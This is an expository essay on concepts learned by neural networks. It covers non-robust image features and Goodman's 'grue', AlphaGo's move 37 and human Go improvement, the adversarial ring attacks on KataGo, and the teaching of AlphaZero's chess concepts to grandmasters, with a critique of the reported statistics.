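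On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of images in 200 classes, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the performance of full photographs when the network learned by classification, but 14.1% when it learned by restoring noisy pictures. Robust features gave 88.0% with classification and 86.1% with restoration. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

The conclusion may be too strong. In the example with 10,000 dots, knowing the label would reveal almost nothing about any single dot and would reduce the average squared error in restoring the picture by about 0.25%. A network trained to restore pictures therefore gains little accuracy from learning the pattern, even though the pattern is in every picture and identifies the class almost perfectly. Poor results with such a network show only that the pattern is faint, which everyone already accepted.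 Training a network to match altered copies of a picture is a fairer test, but the alterations may remove fine detail.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim of Ilyas and colleagues to medical images. The retinal photographs could be an example, since Korot and colleagues suspected that their network succeeded by using many fine variations, which would be an ensemble in Goh's sense. But *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary, unaltered test photographs on which robustly trained networks do better than standard ones, and argues that fragile features mislead the standard networks there, even though nobody is attacking them.

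### Grue and the habit of trusting green

A scientist who finds a pattern in past cases has to decide whether to expect it in new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this is harder than it looks. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green before 2040 or blue from then on. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds will be green in 2041 and the second implies that they will be blue.

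In Goodman's terms, "green" is projectible, meaning that past cases support applying it to new ones, and "grue" is not. It is hard to explain why. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but so would a definition of "green" written by someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue before *t*, green after it). They could define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, and would find our word as suspicious as we find theirs. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying and justifying, which may be an accident of history.

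W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that evolution shaped our senses to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors survive, so the properties that strike us as natural deserve some initial trust. This is a practical reason to rely on those properties, but it does not show that unnatural ones fail to support reliable predictions about new cases. Quine expected mature sciences to replace inborn ideas of similarity with whatever properties appear in their most successful theories.

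Buckner argues that this pragmatism gives Quine's followers a reason to take non-robust features seriously. The features are unnatural in Quine's sense, since people do not notice them, but they have predicted the labels of new photographs. If sciences made better predictions by using these features, a pragmatist should probably accept their use. Buckner suspects that networks which predict how proteins fold may use such features. He concedes that explanations based on them might never give people the feeling of understanding that some philosophers consider essential to an explanation.

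The evidence that these features are projectible is weaker than it may appear, though, because the test photographs in CIFAR-10 come from the same collection as the training photographs. The test photographs are like more emeralds examined before *t* in Goodman's story. Success with them shows that a pattern holds throughout the collection, but not that it would hold for photographs taken with other cameras or in other places. This also applies to visible features, but people have tested those on many more kinds of picture.

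### Between signal and noise

Buckner distinguishes artefacts, which are patterns that the method of processing helps to produce, from both noise and real properties of the thing in the picture. Researchers often argue as if a pattern must be one of the last two. A lens flare, which may appear when a photographer points a camera towards the sun, is an example of an artefact. Its position and brightness carry information about the light source, so it is not noise. But its shape depends on the lens, and the row of bright discs in the picture does not exist in the landscape.

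The Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics is a purer case. An engineer can approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots before it settles. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it is a bad guide to the signal's value there. Buckner also gives an example from his own experience. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him the visual disturbance of a migraine. During his time there, the disturbance perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

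The networks' patterns might be like the shimmer, or they might be like the plumage of certain birds. Many birds have a type of colour-detecting cell that people lack, so feathers that look dull to us may have striking contrasts for them. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them could not explain why a mating display works. A pattern that people cannot see is therefore not necessarily an artefact. People can also understand some patterns they cannot see. For example, a biologist can measure the light that feathers reflect and explain what the female responds to.

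Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what people want from the image. J. J. Abrams wanted lens flares in a *Star Trek* film to suggest a bright future, and one fan counted 721 of them. Someone trying to work out what objects were on the set would consider them artefacts.

### Three tests for an artefact

Buckner proposes testing whether a pattern is an artefact by tracing its cause, checking whether different methods also find it, and seeing what happens when researchers intervene on it. He sketched this as a research programme, but the experiments on non-robust features already allow partial answers.

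Early networks that generate pictures covered them with a faint checkerboard pattern. Engineers traced the pattern to the size of the steps in which the network moved its filters, and found ways to reduce it. Fragile features have no such simple cause. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that they contained mainly the features that a robust network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network kept 21.9% accuracy under the attack that had reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Since they had changed only the photographs, part of the cause must lie in the photographs.

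Some fragility comes from the network itself. Nakkiran trained a network to separate nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. The pictures contained no fragile pattern to learn, and a simple classifier could have withstood changes of 0.9 in every pixel. But the network memorised the wrong labels, and afterwards a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse almost all its answers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks are also fragile because they pack more features into a layer than it has units, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs" that do not, so a single explanation should not be applied to all adversarial examples.

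Checking whether different methods find the same patterns, which Buckner calls triangulation, also gives mixed results. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the photographs with moved labels. The better a design learned from them, the more often pictures made to fool the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that design. This suggests that different designs find many of the same patterns. But all five designs learned by classifying labelled photographs, and the patterns worked much less well when Li and colleagues changed how networks learned. Buckner anticipated that researchers would not know which part of a method to vary until they knew which part produced a pattern.

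Intervention is the hardest of the three to apply. Migraine medicine would have stopped the shimmer without changing the forest, which shows that the shimmer was not part of the forest. Editing a photograph of a panda cannot show whether a faint pattern belongs to the panda, because even painting out a real feature, such as the ears, leaves the panda unchanged. A proper test would have to change the object itself. For example, a researcher could alter the knit of a sweater, photograph it again and see whether the pattern changes as predicted. The experiments with mislabelled training sets changed only pictures and labels, so they do not show whether the patterns belong to the objects. Buckner also accepts that intervention may be too strict a requirement, and that some sciences may have to settle for patterns that hold across many situations.

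Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. This does not follow from their definitions, because "the average dot is brighter by 0.05" would be both. It may still be true of many real features, if an accurate description would have to list thousands of tiny contributions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found patterns that are easier to study. Each one causes mistakes when added to many different photographs, and a researcher can print it, measure it and test parts of it separately. People cannot see these features in a photograph and mostly have no description of them, so they are unexplained and in some cases perhaps unsurveyable, but none of the experiments gives a reason to think that they are untranslatable.

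## Go: moves no expert expected, and positions the programs misjudge

The patterns in photographs were hard to study because people could not see them, but Go players can see the whole board. They take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them. If a Go program has a concept that people lack, it must be a way of judging stones that people can also see.

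Go positions are hard to judge. A player has about 250 possible moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the remaining pieces. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, explains that this doesn't work in Go, where every stone has the same value and the lead depends on which groups survive and connect. Buckner notes that experts often cannot state rules for their choices and instead talk about "influence", "connection" and "stability".

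### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. Its policy network was trained on 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict where a person would play. The program then played millions of games against itself, and its value network learned from those games to predict the winner from a given position.

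The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, examines one line of play after another. To decide which move to look at next, programs of this kind give each candidate a score such as

score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of the lines examined after the move, and *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move. The program has examined the move *n* times and all moves *N* times in total, and *c* is a constant.

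Suppose *c* is 1, a conventional move has *P* = 0.4 and a strange one has *P* = 0.0001. After 100 examinations, 99 of them of the conventional move, the last term is still 0.04 for that move and only 0.001 for the strange one. After 10,000 examinations, 9,900 of the conventional move and 99 of the strange one, the terms are only 0.004 and 0.0001, so the choice depends mostly on the average results. If the strange move averages 0.58 and the conventional one 0.52, the program keeps returning to the strange move and, given enough time, plays it. The policy network's predictions of human moves therefore steer the search early on, but good results can outweigh them.

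Buckner reports that AlphaGo's policy networks, playing without search, beat Pachi, one of the best earlier programs, in 85% of games, although Pachi simulated more than 100,000 games each turn. Because earlier programs had used the same kind of search as AlphaGo, he concludes that AlphaGo owed its success mainly to what its networks had abstracted from experience.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. On the 37th move of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge, which tradition strongly discouraged at that stage (Envisioning, *move 37*). The commentator Michael Redmond thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly (*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*). Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had thought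 of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative.

AlphaGo's developers found that the program had put the chance of a person playing its move at 1 in 10,000. This number measures how unusual the move was, but gives little information about what kind of concept lay behind it. Google gives the same figure for a move that a person did think of, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which threw AlphaGo into a series of basic errors and won Lee the game.

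AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a known technique for curbing an opponent's influence before it grows, according to the South Korean newspaper article *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃* (Kyunghyang Shinmun). The move was surprising because no professional would have chosen it at that point. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had advised the developers, was puzzled too, but he said that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with other play. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the stone as decisive about a hundred moves later. This is the company's account of its own success, but AlphaGo did win the game.

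*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the later journal version of the chess study by Schut and colleagues, gives move 37 as a prominent example of machine-only knowledge, or M − H. This category also includes new connections between familiar concepts. AlphaGo may have found the move using distinctions that people already made, as the delivery firm's program did when it found its van round. But the search relied on the value network's evaluation of the resulting positions, and the network may have used a feature for which players had no word. Nobody can tell which from the move alone. Players lacked at least a reason to play a shoulder hit there, and they could learn the general idea from an explanation.

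### Professional play after 2016

In 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about the game. Researchers can use records of professional games to check how wrong people were and how much they have learned since.

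In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo, a freely available program far stronger than any person, chose its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The researchers' Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

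They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. Their Novelty Index is 60 minus that move's number, so a game that first departs from all earlier games at move 10 scores 50.

The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years. After AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2017, it rose sharply, and players began to leave known sequences earlier. Measured by the estimated chance of winning, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points and novel ones by about 1.11. Before the programs arrived, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than an ordinary one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points.

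Another comparison makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a study in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to an open-source program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

A harder problem is that players were scored against KataGo's judgements, so those who trained with such programs would score higher just by adopting the programs' judgements, including any mistaken ones. Results in actual games offer a partial check. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the professional Park Jung-sang, who thought that without ten years of learning from AI, winning would have been difficult even with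 three stones. That is one expert's opinion of one short match, and Shin said he could not be confident of winning consistently with two stones.

### Copying a move and understanding it

Players can adopt a move without understanding it. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that players now train to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when the reasoning behind those moves remains mysterious. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as an algorithm, and suggests that players may copy its solutions and pass them on. Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI recommendations 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

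He used both memory and judgement in his match against KataGo. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he followed an opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error. He could have done this from memory alone, but with his 102nd move he started a fight that he had planned to avoid, and won it. In the first game, he had not expected KataGo's third move. He said that it made all his preparation useless, and he lost.

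New positions are therefore the best place to look for understanding. Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, which suggests that Ke Jie exaggerated. The other moves still improved after 2016. So did replies to an opponent who had just played a different move from KataGo's choice, and moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21. To check whether players had copied their new moves from AI programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, as if they had been played before 2016. This hardly changed the rise in novelty.

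Memorising whole sequences cannot explain all of this. Players seem to have learned something general, though not necessarily what the program computes. A professional may have formed her own rule that agrees with KataGo's judgement in most positions, just as someone who checks her weather guesses against the forecast every morning may become good at reading clouds without learning the equations behind it. To show that players had learned a concept from the program, researchers would have to identify it in the network and teach it to them, as researchers later tried to do with chess grandmasters.

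### Groups that the programs misjudge

KataGo seriously misjudges some large groups of its own stones that form a closed ring around other stones. It treats such a group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) exposed this weakness in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a second program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

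The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home equipment. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

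Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings, the usual way of comparing strength, cannot describe these results because they place every player on a single scale. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player 1,285 points behind should win about one game in 1,600, but such predictions can fail when results form a cycle.

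People could also learn the trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the weakness to beat several other strong programs. A person can see this mistake and explain it to a beginner, unlike the faint patterns that fool image classifiers.

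### Why the mistake happens

A group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. Players usually make a group safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups.

A local method that works on a line could go wrong on a ring. Suppose people standing in a line want to count the lamps they are holding, but each can talk only to their neighbors. Each person adds the reports from the left and the right and gets the correct total. If the line closes into a circle, a report of one lamp can travel both ways around and reach someone on the far side twice. Similarly, a group with one eye might look as if it had two. This simplified example illustrates the kind of error Wu had in mind, but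 KataGo's actual calculation may be different.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. The evidence from inside the network is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's representations of the two positions were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. KataGo's network therefore registers some difference between a complete ring and a broken one, but it lacks a reliable way to use that difference to judge whether the group will survive.

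### Attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the dangerous rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win even one game in 50 against a new version that examined 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version, even when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

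Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. For the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo practised against a series of attacks. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a network designed for images. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
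|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used rings, varying their size or the stones inside them in ways that make little difference to a human defender. The repairs made the programs harder to attack. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. But each program had learned to handle the rings it had practised on without learning what they had in common. The December 2023 version, examining 512 positions per move, also lost 91% of its games to an attack that did not involve rings.

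The transformer result shows that a program can make the mistake without convolution. The program may still be using a local method, because a transformer could learn one too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training in which a program plays only against itself. If neither side knows how to exploit a ring, misjudging one rarely loses the game. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, it withstood the ring positions better but remained vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still used the problem as a standard example, citing the original attack in its survey of related work.

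Before anyone trained a program to attack KataGo, its way of judging groups had passed every ordinary test. It had helped KataGo beat all human opponents, and professionals had used the program as a teacher for years without exploiting the flaw. The method was right in the positions that good players reach and wrong in positions that they have no reason to create. Superhuman results can therefore rest on a concept that amateurs could correct. Experts thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake until the game proved them wrong, but amateurs who see KataGo treat a doomed ring as safe are right to think it has made a mistake. They could not have judged from KataGo's strength in ordinary games whether they or the program was wrong.

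## Chess: extracting AlphaZero's concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

Records of Go games show that professionals improved after 2016, but not which concepts, if any, they learned from Go programs. A group based mainly at Google DeepMind tried to extract specific concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, and teach them to top chess players. Chess is well suited to this because players have spent centuries naming and recording its concepts, so researchers have a fair idea of which ones people already know.

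AlphaZero started with random weights and learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and predicts the result of the game. A tree search like AlphaGo's then uses these outputs to choose a move.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) first looked for concepts that people already had. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional program whose programmers wrote human chess knowledge into formulas for things like king safety. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own. One of the simplest equals 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise.

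The researchers calculated each concept's value for positions from 100,000 human games and ran the same positions through AlphaZero's network. For each concept and each layer, they trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, fitted to match the concept's value. A penalty on large weights kept most of the weights at zero. If the probe works on new positions, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

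The probes worked for many concepts. They usually failed on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training made the information readable. Accuracy often stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the number of pieces of each kind on each side. After about 128,000 steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. Mobility and king safety began to matter later than piece counts.

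Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the researchers, judged games between early versions of AlphaZero before seeing any of these results. He thought the version from training step 16,000 estimated the value of pieces only crudely, and that later versions differed mostly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

AlphaZero learned without human labels, so finding human concepts in it is better evidence that some of them are useful for the task than finding them in a network trained on labelled photographs. But like the search for the basketball direction, a probe can find only concepts that people already have, and it does not show that the network uses them. McGrath and colleagues also split the layers' activity into recurring parts without using human concepts, and most of the parts from the later layers remain unexplained. As AlphaZero became stronger, its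 representations at first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely, and then less closely.

### Finding a direction for a plan

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero represents and people do not, which the probes had missed. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a method that starts from positions AlphaZero learned to handle late in training. To find them, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, so that the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves.

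In each position, the search examines many lines of play, prefers one and rates others lower. Let *z*⁺ₜ be a layer's representation of the position after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ the representation after *t* moves of a rejected line. The method looks for a list of numbers *v* that solves this problem:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t* up to *T*

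Here *v* · *z* is the weighted sum that measures how strongly a concept is present, and *T* is the length of the line. At every step, the concept must score at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

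Minimising the total size of the entries makes most of them zero, which is how the researchers implemented their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. The problem is convex, so a program can't get stuck on an answer that is best only among nearby answers.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, and the chosen line passes through (3, 1) and (4, 1.5) while the rejected line passes through (1, 2) and (3, 1). A list of zeros would trivially satisfy the inequalities, so a working program also needs a minimum gap between the two scores, say 1. The list (1, 0) qualifies because it scores the chosen line 3 and 4 and the rejected line 1 and 3. The list (0.75, 0.5) also qualifies, with gaps of exactly 1 at both steps, but its entries add up to 1.25. The method picks the list with the smaller total, (1, 0), which ignores the second unit.

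The layers that the researchers searched have 16,384 units. With so many numbers to adjust, a program can probably find a *v* that fits almost any single position, whether or not that *v* represents anything. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. They still expected some or many of the results to be familiar concepts or to fit only one position.

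### Can another network learn it?

To remove useless concepts, the researchers tested whether each one could help another player. They first looked for more positions where the same *v* satisfied all the inequalities, and called these positions the concept's prototypes. They then trained a "student" network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

The student had to understand chess without knowing the concept, so they used an earlier saved version of AlphaZero. They measured what it knew by its overlap with the finished program, the "teacher":

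overlap = (test positions where both prefer the same move) / (all test positions)

During the lessons, gradient descent reduced the difference between the two networks' move probabilities, summed over the training prototypes. For one position the difference is

KL = Σ *p*(*m*) · log( *p*(*m*) / *q*(*m*) )

where *p*(*m*) is the teacher's probability for move *m*, *q*(*m*) is the student's, and the sum covers all the moves. If the teacher gives two moves 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives each 0.5, the difference is about 0.19. It is zero only when the two agree completely.

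Students that began from step 16,000 of AlphaZero's training needed only fifty passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level on new prototypes that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play. Students that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have improved their chess in general, as well as teaching them the particular concept.

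This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers attribute the losses to their rule for choosing a student, which was to take the latest saved version with an overlap below 0.2. Perhaps for many concepts even early versions agreed with the finished program too often to count as ignorant. The 97.6% is therefore not the share of concepts that students tried and failed to learn, and it is weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts are hard to teach.

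### Is it missing from human games?

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, along with positions from games by grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. They first compared the ranks of the two resulting sets of representations. A set's rank is the number of independent directions in which its points spread out. For instance, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

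| Where | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than positions from the grandmasters' games, about 5% more, so at least 412 directions in AlphaZero's games lie outside the space of the human games. The researchers point out that a greater variety of positions does not explain the difference, because at the input AlphaZero's games span slightly fewer directions than the human games. They took the result as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts missing from human ones, and they searched for such concepts in layers 19 and 23.

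That argument has a gap, because new combinations of familiar elements do not raise the rank at the input. Suppose one collection has two positions, one with a knight on square A, written (1, 0), and one with a bishop on square B, written (0, 1). A second collection has the same two positions and a third with both pieces, written (1, 1). Both collections have rank 2. But if a later layer adds a unit that responds only when both pieces are present, the three points become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the second collection has rank 3. The extra directions could therefore reflect unusual arrangements of pieces rather than new ideas about them.

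A second measure applies to each concept separately. From each set of games, the researchers derived a list of standard directions, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another. They then tried to rebuild *v* from the first *k* directions on each list:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*u*ᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

Each "min" is the smallest squared error over all choices of the multipliers β or γ. For example, if *k* is 1, *v* is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the first human direction is (1, 0, 0), the closest fit is (0.6, 0, 0), with an error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's first direction is (0, 0, 1), the error is 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.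 Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

The score compares positions that people reached with positions that AlphaZero reached, using AlphaZero's network to represent both. It doesn't measure what grandmasters know, so a plan that players understand but rarely play because they consider it bad could count as novel. The researchers chose a numerical score to avoid arguments about novelty, which they accept is also difficult to judge by eye because any new chess idea resembles older, more general ones.

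### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts that differed from player to player, with four puzzles per concept in each round. Each puzzle was a prototype for which the player had to find the best continuation.

In the first phase, the grandmasters solved puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles together with the lines that AlphaZero preferred. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. Nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept or described any concept to them. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts, and a right move with wrong reasoning counted as wrong. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a total that apparently counts the first set twice.

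| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The journal version prints 7 of 15 for the last player's second score, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it fits 16.)

All four players improved, and nearly half of the total gain came from one of them. Before any teaching, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's plan for an acceptable reason in 13 puzzles, a quarter of the total, so they could already work out at least some of what passed the novelty filter.

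### A provoked pawn and an attack that changes sides

A grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before being taught one of the concepts and 2 of 4 afterwards. In one of the first-phase puzzles for that concept, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose a solid square near the centre, as most textbooks would recommend. AlphaZero put the bishop on a more advanced square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

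This seemingly wasted move draws forward the black pawn that chased the bishop, leaving Black's king less well protected. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. Players sometimes sacrifice a queen, normally to win at once, but here White keeps bringing out more pieces. White stands better, but would be lost if the black pawn were still on its old square.

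In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move. Its purpose becomes clear five moves later, when White pushes one of the pawns in front of its own king and lets Black take it. Players learn to avoid moving these pawns because they shelter the king, but here the sacrifice opens lines at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the queen move useful and the later pawn push "not natural".

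According to the researchers, a quiet move in both puzzles improves White's position and prepares a long-term sacrifice that most players would not consider. They admit that it is not clear exactly what the puzzles have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. They also found connections between the concept and ones that have human names, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces.

Each element of these plans, such as provoking a weakness, sacrificing a queen or opening lines, is familiar to players, but the combination surprised the grandmasters. The researchers conjecture that people and AlphaZero differ in which concepts they apply to a given position. For instance, AlphaZero seems to give less weight to the value of pieces. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use familiar concepts in new positions. The researchers count this as knowledge that only the machine had, but it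 would be a weaker result than learning a concept with no equivalent in human chess.

The players did less well on other concepts. Of the 13, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Another of AlphaZero's plans shows how examples might fail to teach someone. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press on. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to White's back row and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

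If a player studied four plans like this one and scored no better on four new puzzles, we couldn't tell from her score whether no person could learn the concept or there was another reason. She might have learned only to look at the other side of the board, which is sound advice but doesn't tell her when to abandon an attack. A longer course might fix that. The new puzzles might also have been harder than the old ones. Schut and colleagues describe some of the puzzles as too difficult or not instructive. Or she might have understood the plan and disagreed with it, as one grandmaster did in rejecting AlphaZero's move as "practically" wrong.

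### How much the scores prove

With so few puzzles, scores could change a fair amount by chance. If teaching had no effect and each puzzle were independent of the others, a difference as large as 13 versus 24 out of 52 would occur 2% to 4% of the time, depending on the statistical test. Counting by concept gives a similar result. Scores changed on ten concepts, and if rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten would rise about 5.5% of the time.

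*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small to fit the published counts. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. However the changes were distributed among the concepts, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than reported.

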